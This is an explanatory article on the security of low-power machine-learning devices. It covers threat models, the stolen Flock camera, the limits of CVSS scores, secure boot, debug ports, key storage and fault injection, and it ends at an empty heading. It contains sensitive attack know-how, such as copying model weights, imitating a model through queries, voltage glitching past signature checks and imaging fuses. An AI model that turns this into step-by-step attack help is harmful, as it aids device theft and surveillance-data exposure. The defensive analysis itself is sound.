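# Securing machine-learning systems on low-power edge devices

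## Low-power devices that run machine learning, and why their security is hard

An edge device processes data where it collects them, instead of sending everything to a data centre. Some edge devices are phones or small computers. Many more contain only a microcontroller, a low-cost chip that combines processor, memory and sensor connections and usually has kilobytes of working memory. Machine learning on such chips is called TinyML. *From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning* (Somvanshi, Islam and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual definition of TinyML as inference (running an already trained model on new data) on less than a milliwatt of power and often with 32 to 512 KB of working memory. Typical products are doorbells that detect people, wristbands that monitor a heartbeat and vibration sensors on factory pumps.

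Manufacturers like local inference because the answer comes without a round trip to a server, the raw recordings can stay on the device, and the radio, which drains the battery, can stay off most of the time. But it also puts the model and the software around it on a device that may be installed somewhere like a porch, where strangers can reach it.

### From the sensor to the radio

In *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) connected an image sensor to three commercial microcontroller boards. This setup reasonably represents a real camera that switches a signal on when it detects a person. The sensor delivers up to 30 frames per second. A simple two-wire link and a copying circuit inside the chip move each frame into a buffer in working memory, which leaves the processor free to run the machine-learning model. Nothing on this route verifies that a frame came through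 the lens, and in the experiment a second microcontroller imitated the sensor and supplied whatever images the researchers chose.

Ordinary code next preprocesses the input so that it has the shape the model expects, for example by cropping and rescaling a picture or turning a sound recording into a table of frequencies. This code is part of the firmware, the software stored permanently on the device. An attacker who alters the preprocessing code can change every answer without changing the model.

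The inference runtime then loads the model and carries out its calculations layer by layer, using the weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model computes. Flash memory, which keeps its contents without power, normally holds the weights, while working memory holds intermediate results. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026), which presents a protection scheme for microcontrollers, notes that someone who controls the device can copy unprotected weights from flash or capture them while the model runs.

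Weights usually start life as 32-bit floating-point numbers, which are too bulky for these chips. Quantization replaces them with small integers, most often of 8 bits. In the common scheme an engineer picks a step size *s* and an offset *z* and stores a value *x* as

*q* = round(*x*/*s*) + *z*,

so that *s*(*q* − *z*) recovers *x* approximately. Eight bits allow 256 levels, so weights between −1 and 1 end up on a grid with steps of about 0.008. A model with 400,000 weights shrinks from 1.6 MB to 400 KB, usually with little loss of accuracy. Integer arithmetic also suits the hardware, since many microcontrollers have no circuit for floating-point calculation.

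Rounding turns the smooth function inside the model into a series of flat steps, but the standard calculations for finding misleading inputs need a slope to follow. Earlier tests therefore found quantized models at least as hard to fool as the originals. Huckelberry and colleagues got around this problem by attacking a smooth imitation of the model first, which suggests that some of the apparent resistance came from unsuitable attacks.

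Some products add an accelerator, a circuit that performs the model's multiplications in bulk. Several accelerators, including Google's Coral Edge TPU and Qualcomm's Hexagon NPU, run only quantized models, so a designer who uses one of them must quantize the model. An accelerator also adds another place through which the weights may pass. Oesch, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure AI at the Edge Threats, Defenses, and Open Research Challenges*, stress that security depends on how all these parts interact. For example, a manufacturer can encrypt a model in storage and still expose its weights when the device runs it.

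At the end of the path, the model produces a label or a set of scores. On a small device, the visible result may be a single pin changing voltage. If the device has a radio, it may send an alert to a phone, a gateway or a server, and attackers can use that connection to get in. Oesch and colleagues describe the case of Verkada, a security-camera company whose products ran inference on site. In 2021, intruders exploited weak passwords and poor network controls to reach 150,000 live customer cameras, without needing to attack a model.

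### Size classes

"Edge AI" covers machines of very different size. Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *TinyML Security*, the first broad survey of the subject, compare these examples:

| Device | Working memory | Storage | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| DISCO-F746NG (microcontroller board) | 340 KB | 1 MB | 216 MHz |
| NUCLEO-L4R5ZI (microcontroller board) | 640 KB | 2 MB | 120 MHz |
| CY8CPROTO-062-4343W (microcontroller board) | 1 MB | 2 MB | 150 MHz |
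| Raspberry Pi 5 (single-board computer) | 8 GB | up to 2 TB | 2.4 GHz |
| Samsung Galaxy S24 (phone) | 8 GB | 512 GB | 3.2 GHz |

The Raspberry Pi has a clock 20 times as fast as the NUCLEO board's and about 13,000 times as much memory. The survey describes a gap of two to three orders of magnitude, but its own figures show a gap of four for memory. A protection that only slows a microcontroller down may be tolerable, but one that needs tens of megabytes of memory cannot run on it.

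Phones and smart cameras lie between the microcontroller and the server, with cameras found at both ends of that range. The memory management unit, hardware that gives each program its own memory and keeps the others out, is a more useful boundary than any single number. *Terminology for Constrained-Node Networks* (Bormann, 2026), a working draft for the body that standardises internet protocols, divides devices roughly along this line. Processors above the line can run Linux, from home routers with 16 to 128 MB upwards. Microcontrollers, which have up to about 1 MB, fall below it, and a bug in their radio code may expose the model's weights because little separates the weights from that code. Some microcontrollers have a simpler memory protection unit, which helps if the developer configures it.

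Security advice that works for one class of device can fail for another, and experts do not always agree on where it fails. In their 2024 survey, Huckelberry and colleagues treat TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic, as beyond TinyML devices. Bormann, however, writes that chips with about 10 KB of working memory struggle with TLS in its original form, while those with about 50 KB can run most of the protocols used on laptops. All three microcontroller boards in the table have several times 50 KB. Huckelberry and colleagues therefore seem too pessimistic about chips of this size, though the machine-learning model has to share the same memory and, as they acknowledge, hardly anyone has studied the trade-off.

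A designer may read that a protected area of the processor will guard the keys, but the cheapest chips, such as those with Arm's Cortex-M0 processor, have no such area. It therefore helps to check which chip a recommendation for "edge AI" was written for.

### A few security tools

Most defences for these devices combine a few tools. One is the hash, a short, fixed-length fingerprint of a file. Changing one bit of the firmware produces a completely different hash, and with a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. But a hash cannot show who made the file, because someone who replaces the firmware can also replace the hash beside it.

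A digital signature closes that gap with a pair of keys, which are numbers that control cryptographic operations. The manufacturer signs the hash of the firmware with a private key that only it holds. Each device holds the matching public key, which can only check signatures, so a thief who reads it out still cannot sign firmware. Nobody must be able to replace the public key, so manufacturers often burn it permanently into the chip, which then checks the firmware's signature before running it.

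Symmetric encryption uses the same key to scramble data and to recover them. It takes much less computation than a signature, which matters on a battery-powered device, but product descriptions often overstate the protection it provides. A device that uses encrypted weights must be able to decrypt them, so the key, or some means of obtaining it, has to be on the device. If all units share that key, an attacker who extracts it from one unit can decrypt the weights on the rest. Encryption alone also doesn't show whether anyone has altered the data.

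The key can be kept in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a processor that other software on the device cannot read or change, even if an attacker has taken over the operating system. The TEE can also run the code that uses the key. On microcontrollers with TrustZone-M, Arm's version, Kiri and colleagues put the protected working memory at tens of kilobytes, far too little for most models. A TEE also doesn't hide the chip's power consumption, which a patient attacker with a probe may be able to measure to learn secrets.

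### Why ordinary security practice breaks down

An update can fix a flaw discovered after sale, but installing one is harder on a microcontroller than on a server, which can do it overnight. The microcontroller must receive the new firmware over a slow link, spend energy writing it, and preferably keep the old version until the new one works. If the device has 2 MB of storage and its firmware and weights together take up 1.2 MB, two complete copies do not fit. A coin cell holds roughly 0.65 watt-hours, enough to supply one milliwatt for about four weeks, so many devices sleep nearly all the time and cannot be reached when a patch comes out.

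Bormann's draft has a category for devices that cannot be updated at all, so their owners can only discard them. The cause is largely economic, because designers of small chips tend to use manufacturing improvements to lower cost and power consumption instead of adding capacity. Waiting for microcontrollers with more capacity is therefore a poor plan.

Strangers can also touch the device, because a sensor has to be near the thing it measures, which may be a front door, a lamp post or a field. An attacker can steal or buy one and work on it for weeks. They can try the debug port that engineers used during development, copy the flash memory, record how much power the device draws, or disturb its power supply. Server security relies so heavily on locked rooms that its checklists barely mention them. Attackers' access and potential gain vary considerably between products.

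The remaining difficulty is that the checklists were written for a large computer with an operating system, a permanent connection and an administrator. *Considerations for Managing Internet of Things (IoT) Cybersecurity and Privacy Risks* (Boeckl, Fagan and colleagues, 2019), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes three ways in which connected devices differ from ordinary computers. The devices act on the physical world, staff often cannot manage or monitor them in the usual way, and their built-in security features are different.

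NIST points out that a device without secure updates cannot satisfy the agency's own control on fixing flaws. The vulnerability scans that an auditor would expect also do not work on many devices. Some have "no way to install security software", as Michael Fagan, who co-wrote the guide, said in a NIST announcement, yet an attacker can still find them on the network.

People then have to do the work, which is slow across a fleet, meaning all the deployed devices that one organisation has to maintain. If a technician needs five minutes per device, one change to a fleet of 10,000 takes 833 hours, or about 21 working weeks for one person. Security measures can also conflict with safety. Locking a laptop after a suspicious event delays its user, but locking a heart monitor may endanger a patient.

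### What machine learning adds

These problems also affect connected devices that have no model, such as a simple thermostat. Machine learning makes security more important, first because the weights are worth stealing. Kiri and colleagues note that training takes computing time and the labour of collecting and cleaning data. A competitor can avoid that work by buying one device and copying the weights from its flash memory.

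The same theft endangers customers, because all units of a product often hold the same model. *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses attackers who take the model from one device, study it and prepare inputs that fool the others. It assumes the attacker can unpack a phone app. Extracting the model is not as easy on every microcontroller, but a stolen model still endangers the other units.

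An attacker may not need to copy the weights. In the 2026 experiment, Huckelberry and colleagues fed 50,000 images to the target model and trained an imitation on its outputs. At 30 frames per second, supplying the images would take about 28 minutes. They warn that an attacker could reuse physical tricks against a whole product line, such as a sticker that hides a car from parking-fee detectors. If nobody can update the devices, such a trick may work for as long as they stay in service.

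Wrong answers are also harder to notice than crashes, which someone eventually reports. A person detector that reports an empty porch sends the same signal whether the porch is empty, the model has made an ordinary error or an attacker has interfered. Ordinary errors are common. One of the standard test models in that experiment was 85.3% accurate before any attack, so it got about one image in seven wrong. A single error is therefore poor evidence of tampering. Oesch and colleagues worry most about changes that degrade a model only under conditions the attacker has chosen, because routine checks would probably miss them.

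Researchers were slow to study the security of low-power devices that run machine learning, perhaps because the subject spans two specialties. People who study attacks on models have mostly ignored the device, and people who secure embedded devices have concentrated on firmware, keys and protocols. Huckelberry and colleagues counted about 347 publications from 2015 to 2023 on TinyML models, hardware and software, and 9 on TinyML security. Many of the security papers used TinyML to protect something else.

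That count is now out of date. Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, searched for work from 2019 to 2025 on attacks and defences for models that run on the device, and found 260 distinct records. Their method section reports that they kept 61 after screening, 17 on attacks and 44 on defences, although their introduction gives the total as 71. Their search included phones, so comparing the 260 records with the earlier 9 does not measure growth. An undated abstract under Huckelberry's name puts security at fewer than 5% of TinyML publications, which would also fit the old count. Experiments on real microcontroller boards that appeared in 2026, including *Breaking TinyML* and *VECODI*, are clearer signs of change.

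In the newer literature, about a third of the attack papers that Tsiatsikas and colleagues selected concern inputs designed to fool a model, but none of the defence papers addresses such inputs. Half of the defence papers concern protection against theft. The search terms may explain part of this mismatch, since the defence query included obfuscation and trusted execution but not adversarial training, a standard way of making models harder to fool.

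## Deciding what to protect and from whom

A threat model is a written statement of what a product's designers want to protect, which attackers they expect and how much those attackers can spend. Designers need one before they choose any defence, because a measure that stops a thief from opening the device may not stop an attacker on the network. They write it in four steps: they list the assets, choose the attackers, set a budget for each attacker, and record what is out of scope.

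### The assets

For a doorbell that detects people, the list of things to protect might start with the model's weights, the key that decrypts them, and the credentials the doorbell uses to log in to a server. The doorbell may also store data, such as clips waiting for upload, about visitors who never agreed to be recorded. Correct output and availability are easy to forget because they can't be stolen, but they belong on the list too, since a doorbell that misses visitors or has a flat battery doesn't do its job.

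The ranking depends on the product. A vibration sensor on a factory pump records nothing private, and its owner mainly needs the alarm to be right. A company that sells heartbeat wristbands may fear a leak of recordings more than the loss of its model. It helps to write beside each asset what would happen if an attacker got it from one unit or from all of them. A leaked key could put a doorbell company out of business if it opens the clips from every doorbell, but would only embarrass the company if it opens the clips from one.

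Protecting one asset does not protect the rest. As Oesch and colleagues point out, an attacker can fool a model whose weights are secret, and an officially released model can contain a backdoor. Protections can also work against each other. Some chips erase their keys when they detect tampering, which keeps the keys from being stolen, but an attacker who deliberately triggers the erasure may be able to shut down a heart monitor.

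### Four kinds of access

Oesch and colleagues sort attackers by what they can reach. Their four profiles look like this for the doorbell:

| Profile | What the attacker can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Query access | Choose inputs and watch the normal outputs | Holding pictures up to the lens |
| Software control | Control an app, a driver or the operating system, but not the protected area | Exploiting a bug in the radio code |
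| Device capture | Read storage, use debug ports, measure power or emissions, try limited fault injection | Unscrewing the doorbell and taking it home |
| Laboratory access | Also open the chip's package and place probes on its circuits | Working on the bare chip under a microscope |

Fault injection means disturbing a chip, for example through its supply voltage, so that it makes an error useful to the attacker.

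A designer has to check a device against each attacker profile in the table separately, because the profiles are not strictly ordered from weakest to strongest, and a device that withstands capture may still fail against an attacker higher in the table. Attackers can trigger some faults from software. CLKSCREW (2017) used the processor's own power-management controls to cause errors and break Arm's TrustZone, and Plundervolt (2020) broke Intel's SGX the same way. A thief who holds a device, meanwhile, may not control its trusted execution environment. If the manufacturer has locked the debug port and encrypted the storage well, the thief may learn less than a remote intruder who has taken over the operating system.

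Real attackers also change profile during an attack. Someone with physical access to one doorbell can find a flaw in its firmware, then exploit it remotely on other units.

The choice of profiles determines which defences are worth paying for. Oesch and colleagues say that a trusted execution environment protects against software control but against only some kinds of device capture. They ask for a separate justification of the physical protection against laboratory access, whatever other defences the product has. Most makers of cheap sensors will not be able to provide this justification and may reasonably decide not to attempt it.

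### Budgets and exclusions

The claim that a device "resists device capture" is too vague to test, since almost any device resists an attacker who gives up after an hour. Oesch and colleagues ask that security claims include the number of queries or traces, the attacker's time and equipment, and the number of captured devices. A trace is one recording of a device's power use or emissions during a computation.

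The number of queries an attacker can make matters because imitating a model takes many of them. A doorbell that accepts only one frame per second would lengthen the imitation attack in *Breaking TinyML* from 28 minutes to 14 hours. The delay would inconvenience an attacker working by hand at the front door, but it would not hinder one who has the doorbell on a bench.

Huckelberry and colleagues describe a defence that randomly varies the chip's voltage. It protected the chip's secrets from attackers who had 200,000 encryption traces. Reporting the number of traces is useful because readers can convert it into the time an attacker would need. At one trace per second, collecting 200,000 takes about 56 hours. The result doesn't show whether the defence would withstand an attacker who leaves the equipment running for a month.

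Experts disagree about what equipment fault injection requires. In their 2024 survey, Huckelberry and colleagues write that it is often costly and needs state-level tools, while Oesch and colleagues include limited fault injection in ordinary device capture. Evidence in the survey supports the lower estimate for at least some methods, since Huckelberry and colleagues note that attackers often disturb a chip's clock or voltage with another microcontroller, which is cheap. The lower estimate does not extend to lasers, so a threat model should specify which methods it covers instead of including or excluding fault injection as a whole.

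The number of devices an attacker captures matters partly because fault injection can destroy the target, and spare units let the attacker continue after a mistake. More units also help the attacker when the manufacturer gives each device a slightly different model. Oesch and colleagues expect the benefit of this defence to shrink with each additional device captured.

A complete security claim might read: "An attacker who has three devices for a month, up to $5,000 of equipment and up to a million traces cannot recover the key that decrypts the weights." The numbers are illustrative. An outside laboratory could try to disprove a claim this specific, but not one as vague as "military-grade encryption".

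Deciding which attacks to exclude needs the same care. Oesch and colleagues treat a compromised supply chain and stolen signing keys as separate scenarios, and in their main capture scenario they assume that the model's owner releases honest software. Huckelberry and colleagues leave out attacks on trusted execution environments because many TinyML chips have none. Both choices are reasonable, and readers can see what the conclusions do not cover. An exclusion becomes a problem when it removes the most likely attack, as it would if a maker of cameras for roadside poles excluded theft.

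### A stolen roadside camera

The American company Flock Safety makes cameras that photograph passing cars so that police can search for licence plates. The cameras operate in more than 5,000 communities in 49 states, according to *Meet Flock, the $8 billion startup backed by a16z and Tiger* (Gioino, 2026). In September 2026, *Hackers Stole Flock's Camera Software* (Cox, 2026) reported that a group had ripped down a camera from above a roadway, copied nearly all of its storage and passed the files to journalists.

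This camera has a processor like those in midrange phones, not a microcontroller, and runs about 20 of Flock's own apps, according to *Why just destroy them* (Constantin, 2026). The details of its Android system do not apply to a chip with 500 KB of memory, but the decisions about keys do. Oesch and colleagues propose three questions for building a threat model, and enough of the case is public to work through all three.

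A single stolen device can give an attacker both encrypted data and the key to it. Hackers who stole a Flock camera found several unencrypted partitions (separate sections of the storage), one of which contained a key that unlocked another section full of recordings. TechSpot's *Hackers stole a Flock camera and found 27,321 video clips* (2026) reports that the clips were silent and lasted one to two seconds each, for a total of about 8 to 15 hours of video. Flock had accurately described its cameras as protected by on-device encryption, but anyone who could copy the storage got the key along with the footage, without needing power measurements or a laboratory.

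Much of the most sensitive storage stayed encrypted, and the hackers did not get into it. Its keys were presumably not stored in a readable partition. The same attackers, with the same camera and budget, did get into another part of the storage, which is good evidence that key placement made the difference.

The widely repeated figure of 1.6 million images is the number the camera generated, according to TechSpot, which attributes it to logs covering about 21 days. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Former Secret Service cybercrime expert weighs in on privacy*, mistakenly presents it as the number the camera yielded to the hackers. Thousands of clips were still recoverable, which is serious in itself and hard to reconcile with Flock's response to earlier findings that images stayed on a camera only briefly after upload. Flock had also said that an attacker would need physical access. That was true but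 not very reassuring, because people across the United States were already tearing the cameras down.

*What does that exposure enable against other devices?* Most of the evidence comes from Micah Lee, who examined the published copy. Lee (2026), in *Flock cameras are riddled with security vulnerabilities and hard-coded credentials*, found some things directly and inferred others from them:

| In the copied files | Lee's inference | What would settle it |
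|---|---|---|
| Android 8.1 with security patches dated June 2018, in a build from June 2025 | Several publicly known flaws probably work on the camera | A test on a real camera |
| An API key, a password that programs use to reach a service, in a library shared by 19 apps | The key can presumably fetch the login details of any Flock camera | A test by Flock, or with its permission |
| The camera's own login details in readable form | They might still be valid | Flock's server records |

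Lee had no camera to test the known flaws on and did not use the credentials, warning readers that connecting to Flock's servers with them would be illegal. The middle row matters most because, if the inference is right, one stolen camera could let an attacker impersonate many others. The key may be of little use, though, if Flock's server makes further checks before it hands out login details.

The patch date is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a manufacturer can add individual fixes to an old version of Android without changing the date. Flock's security chief, Castaldo (2026), writes in *Flock Security Testing 2026* that the company builds its own patches for Android 8.1 and has decided against replacing the oldest hardware. The post summarises a test by the security firm Bishop Fox, which found 36 issues. Flock had fixed 24 of them, including all nine rated critical or high,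 and left the old Android version open as a medium-severity finding. A customer would have to ask Flock whether its patches cover the flaws that Lee lists. Lee's copy of the firmware also dates from before the test, so newer versions may differ.

Flock Safety says in an undated handout for communities that access to one camera gives no access to any other, and that nobody can reach the company's cloud through a camera. The second claim cannot be literally true of a camera that uploads pictures to a server. Flock probably means that a camera's login allows only what the camera needs to do. That would be good design, but something like Lee's API key could undermine it.

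Little public information exists on how defenders can detect and recover from unauthorized changes to Flock's cameras. Flock told journalists that it had received no report through its disclosure process and lacked the detail to assess the claims. A camera removed from its pole stops reporting, but the recovered logs contain tens of thousands of errors, crashes and reboots, so a loss of contact alone may not have looked unusual.

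Flock can send most fixes to its cameras centrally, without any work by customers, and can cancel the stolen camera's login, but no update can get the clips back. Replacing a shared API key is harder. If the server rejects the old key at once, cameras that have not yet received the new one may be unable to renew their credentials, but the attacker can keep using the old key for as long as the server accepts it.

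Castaldo also reports that Flock has added Secure Boot to its older cameras so that thieves can no longer break in and take stored images. Secure Boot checks the signature of each piece of start-up software. This closes one route to the images, but it would not by itself make it safe to leave a readable key next to the footage.

The hackers needed a physical camera, and nothing published about the theft shows that they entered Flock's cloud, so the company's account stands on this important point. TechSpot says the investigation did not breach the cloud remotely, and Sinkewicz cites an outside expert who agrees. Castaldo goes further and says attackers have never reached the cloud through these devices.

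A separate incident shows why that statement should stay narrow. *Flock now says it got hacked mere weeks before Bishop Fox arrived* (van Pelt, 2026), written by a critic of the company, quotes a notice in which Flock told customers that someone had copied the names, types and locations of their devices from a third-party map service. According to Flock, the person who reported an exposed map key in November 2025 had also used it to take the data. Flock fixed the flaw that December and saw no sign of misuse. It learnt of the copying only nine months later, when the data appeared on a website in September 2026. The notice says that no plate images or video leaked, but a list of camera locations is still useful to anyone planning to steal a camera.

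### What a severity score leaves out

Many companies decide what to fix first with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw from 0 to 10. Huckelberry and colleagues used it in their survey to rate attacks on TinyML devices. Memory extraction, in which an attacker reads out the firmware and weights through a badly protected debug port, scored 4.6, or "medium".

Version 3.1 of the standard adds two numbers. One stands for harm and depends on what the attacker can do to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Memory extraction scores "high" on confidentiality, with a weight of 0.56, and zero on the others:

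impact = 6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 3.60

The other number stands for ease of attack. It multiplies weights for the attacker's location, the complexity of the attack, the privileges the attacker needs and the help they need from a user:

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.20 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.91

The sum is 4.51, which becomes 4.6 because the standard always rounds up to the next tenth. This score uses the physical access weight of 0.20. If an attacker could get the same model weights and data over a network, the access weight would be 0.85, which would raise exploitability to 3.89, the sum to 7.48 and the score to 7.5, or "high".

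Rating an attack lower because it requires physical access makes sense for a server in a locked room, which few attackers will get near. For a camera on a pole, it treats the easiest part of the attack as the main obstacle. The survey's ratings also do little to help set priorities among attacks. Five of the eleven attacks it rates, including power analysis, adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model answer wrongly) and backdoors, score 4.2, mostly because the survey assumes physical access for each.

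Two vulnerabilities in Flock's devices show how much a severity score depends on the access an attacker is assumed to have. CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-47822* (2025) gives 6.4 to a poorly protected debug interface on the company's plate readers, assuming a complex attack that requires physical access. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59407* (2025) gives 9.8 to a private key that Flock left inside an app on its devices, along with the key's password. That is the score for an easy network attack that does high harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Yet an attacker might get the app through the debug interface. A team that fixes vulnerabilities in order of score could fix the key but leave the interface open, and an attacker could then use it to extract any secret Flock stores there later.

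The larger omission is that the CVSS formula has no term for the number of devices that one successful attack exposes. CVSS does have a "scope" setting for damage that spreads beyond the vulnerable component, but turning it on raises the score for memory extraction only from 4.6 to 5.3, whether the damage reaches two devices or 200,000.

Suppose copying one camera costs an attacker $1,000 in time and equipment. If every camera has its own key, copying the next one costs roughly $1,000 again, but if 10,000 cameras share a key, the cost falls to ten cents each. The CVSS score is the same in both cases. A simple remedy is to record beside the score how many devices one successful attack would expose. A flaw rated 4.6 that exposes the whole fleet should usually take priority over one rated 7.5 that affects a single device.

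### Firmware is getting cheaper to read

Estimates of an attacker's budget also go out of date. Reading unfamiliar firmware used to take a specialist weeks, and many manufacturers relied on that without saying so. Lee, working in spare time from the published copy, posted the findings on the day the files came out. The steps in that post need only ordinary tools for unpacking files and decompiling, which turns a finished program back into something like its source code. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59405* (2025), on another secret in a Flock app, says that anyone can "trivially" decompile such programs.

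AI tools reduce the remaining labour. Decompiled code has usually lost its comments and most of its meaningful names, so a person has to work out what each function does. Language models can now do much of this, rewriting the code in readable form and pointing out stored passwords or outdated components. An agent can go through 20 apps, or compare each new firmware version with the last, while its operator does something else. The work suits automation because many results are easy to check, for example by testing whether a key opens a file.

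AI probably saves attackers the most work on microcontrollers. An Android camera has named files and well-known formats, whereas microcontroller firmware is often a single block of unlabeled machine code, whose obscurity used to put off casual attackers. AI helps much less with getting physical access, such as climbing a pole or connecting a probe to a chip, but only one person has to do that. Once a copy of the firmware is public, as Flock's is, everyone else can start from the files.

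Threat models should therefore assume that anyone who obtains the firmware can understand it, and that attackers will use most of their resources to obtain it. Manufacturers can run the same tools on their own firmware before release, with the advantage of having the source code.

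## Securing start-up, debug ports and stored keys

At power-on, a microcontroller runs whatever software is in its flash memory, even if an attacker wrote it there with a programming cable. The usual remedy is secure boot, in which each start-up stage checks the signature of the next before running it. Secure boot does not stop an attacker from copying the flash memory's contents, so a device also needs closed debug ports and keys that an attacker cannot read.

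Raspberry Pi's RP2350 microcontroller, launched in August 2024, is a good example of how these protections work and fail. It costs about a dollar, according to *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge*, and Raspberry Pi has paid outsiders to attack it and published what they found.

### From the boot ROM to the model

IOActive (2025), a security company that attacked the chip, outlines its secure start-up:

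1. The processor begins in the boot ROM, 32 KB of code that the factory builds into the chip and nobody can change afterwards. This code is part of the root of trust, on which all later checks depend.
2. The boot ROM copies the firmware image from an external flash chip into working memory.
3. It reads a public key from the image, computes the key's hash and compares it with a hash in one-time fuses, which are memory cells that the manufacturer can write only once. A key supplied by an attacker fails this comparison.
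4. It uses the key to check the image's signature and runs the image if the signature is valid.

The chip needs to copy the image before checking it. If it checked the image in external flash and then ran it from there, an attacker could swap the contents in between.

In many products, the boot ROM checks a bootloader, which then checks the application. The model should be checked next, but the chain can easily end at the application. For example, an image with 200 KB of code and a 400 KB model does not fit in the RP2350's 520 KB of working memory. A developer may then sign only the code and let the inference runtime read the weights directly from external flash. Other developers separate the two so that they can replace the model without changing the firmware. In both cases, the device can pass every signature check and then run an attacker's model. Oesch and colleagues warn of a similar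 gap in FPGAs, which are chips with configurable circuits, because encrypting the configuration does not protect weights loaded separately.

A simple remedy is to put the model's hash in the signed application and have the application recompute and check it before the first inference, so that the signature indirectly covers the model. The labels and alarm thresholds need to be hashed and checked too, since an attacker can reverse the model's results by swapping "person" and "no person" in a label file, without changing the weights.

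This remedy still leaves a gap if the runtime keeps reading weights from an external chip. An attacker could replace that chip with a circuit that supplies the genuine model during the check and a different one afterwards. The runtime can prevent this by copying each layer into working memory and checking the copy, though this takes extra time. A version of the RP2350 with 2 MB of flash inside the package costs 20 cents more and makes the swap harder.

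A valid signature doesn't show that an image is current, so updates also need rollback protection. The signature check itself can also be faulty. Espressif's *Security Advisory Concerning ECDSA Secure Boot Issue* (June 2026) disclosed that the boot ROM of four ESP32 chips can accept an invalid signature, because it does not properly check that the signature's two numbers are in the permitted range. An attacker who can rewrite the flash can exploit this flaw without special equipment. Because the faulty code is in ROM, an ordinary firmware update cannot correct it. Buyers should therefore look up a chip's known flaws before relying on its secure boot.

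### Debug ports and memory readout

During development, engineers use a debug port to stop the processor, read its memory and load new programs. If the manufacturer leaves the port open, anyone with a cheap adapter can do the same. Huckelberry and colleagues rate writing new contents through such an interface at 6.1 on the CVSS scale and reading at 4.6, because writing threatens both integrity and availability. They note that microcontrollers have built-in safeguards against both reading and writing. The manufacturer has to switch these on in the factory and can check them by trying to connect to a finished unit.

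On the RP2350, the manufacturer sets a permanent flag that disables debugging. The fuse memory holds eight copies of the flag, and the chip treats the flag as set if at least three of them are set, so damage to a few copies does no harm. The fuse memory has 64 pages, each with its own lock. Firmware can tighten a lock until the next reset but cannot loosen it.

Besides the debug port, many chips have a USB or serial bootloader for loading firmware in the factory, which can also give an attacker access. The RP2350's fuses can disable the USB bootloader, but technicians can then no longer update the device over USB. Permanently closing a port also makes returned units harder to diagnose. Some manufacturers prefer a port that opens with a secret key, which is reasonable if every unit has its own key.

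### Where to keep the key

Encrypting a model reduces what must be kept secret from a file of several hundred kilobytes to a key of perhaps 16 bytes. If the key is in the same readable storage as the encrypted data, as it was for some of the footage on the stolen Flock camera, an attacker can copy both at once. The key therefore has to be stored where copying the flash does not expose it. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 hacking challenge 2* describes a tool that encrypts software and data in external flash. The microcontroller decrypts them into its internal working memory at start-up, so someone who removes the flash chip gets only the encrypted contents.

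| Location of the key | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One-time fuses | Little, if the chip has them, but nobody can rewrite a leaked key | Faults while the chip reads the fuses, or imaging in a laboratory |
| Protected flash inside the microcontroller | Little, and the key stays replaceable | A fault may reopen memory readout |
| Separate secure chip | Another part, board space and integration work | The main processor still handles the decrypted weights |
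| Derived from manufacturing variation | Special circuitry and error correction | Software that controls the chip may be able to use the key |

IOActive weakened fuses' reputation for being very hard to read by imaging the RP2350's fuse memory with a focused ion beam. The method shows only whether at least one of two neighbouring cells holds a 1. Raspberry Pi therefore recommends storing each bit in two neighbouring cells, as either 0 and 1 or 1 and 0, which the method cannot distinguish. A 128-bit key then takes 256 bits, a negligible part of the 8 KB available. In case someone learns to read the cells separately, the company suggests storing a larger block of these pairs and hashing it to obtain the key.

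Raspberry Pi describes the readout as painstaking and expensive. Few people would attempt it to get the key to one doorbell, but a competitor might if that key decrypted the model on every doorbell.

A chip can derive a key from manufacturing variation instead of storing it permanently. Small differences between transistors make some memory cells start as 0 and others as 1, in a pattern that differs from chip to chip. A circuit corrects the few cells that vary between start-ups and turns the pattern into a key. An attacker with a microscope cannot find the key in a powered-off chip, but the key exists while the chip is running. An attacker who runs their own code on the chip during that time may be able to decrypt the model without learning the key.

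A separate secure chip works best for login keys, because it can sign a message without releasing the key. It suits model encryption less well, because the microcontroller needs the decrypted weights, so one of the chips has to send either the weights or a key across the circuit board. Secure chips can also fail. Ledger Donjon's *Laser Fault Injection on the TROPIC01 Open-Source Secure Element* describes how researchers used a laser to bypass the chip's signature check and run their own firmware, although the secret storage stayed secure. The chip's maker, Tropic Square, says the audit began in December 2025 and the researchers disclosed the attack in late January 2026. The company describes the conditions for the attack as highly specific and complex.

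Attackers rarely need to break the encryption directly. Espressif's *Security Advisory Concerning Bypassing Secure Boot and Flash Encryption* (2023) describes an attack on the ESP32-C3 and C6 that took about 600,000 power traces and five days, and exposed only 128 bytes of flash at a time. A 400 KB model fills more than 3,000 such blocks, so Espressif reasonably calls decrypting the whole flash this way impractical. But the attack also used a voltage glitch to run code on the chip. Code with enough access can often read the flash through the chip's own decryption circuit, so a fault in the boot process threatens the model more than slow block-by-block recovery does.

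### How a brief disturbance defeats a check

*Bypassing Secure Boot Using Fault Injection* (Black Hat, 2016) illustrates fault injection with a program that opens a door if a key is correct and otherwise keeps it closed. The program checks the key only once, so an attacker who disturbs the processor at that moment may get the door to open with a wrong key, however strong the lock is.

A processor can fetch an instruction, decode it, carry it out and store the result within a few billionths of a second, but only while its supply voltage stays within a certain range. Saß, Mitev and Sadeghi (2023) write in *Oops..! I Glitched It Again!* that a short drop in voltage can make the processor skip the instruction, decode it wrongly, fetch corrupted data or store a wrong result. An attacker mainly varies the timing and length of the drop, and restarts the device after each failure. Disturbed clock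 signals, electromagnetic pulses and laser light can have similar effects.

The older CLKSCREW and Plundervolt attacks are the reason to keep ordinary applications away from a processor's voltage and clock controls.

### Tests on commercial chips

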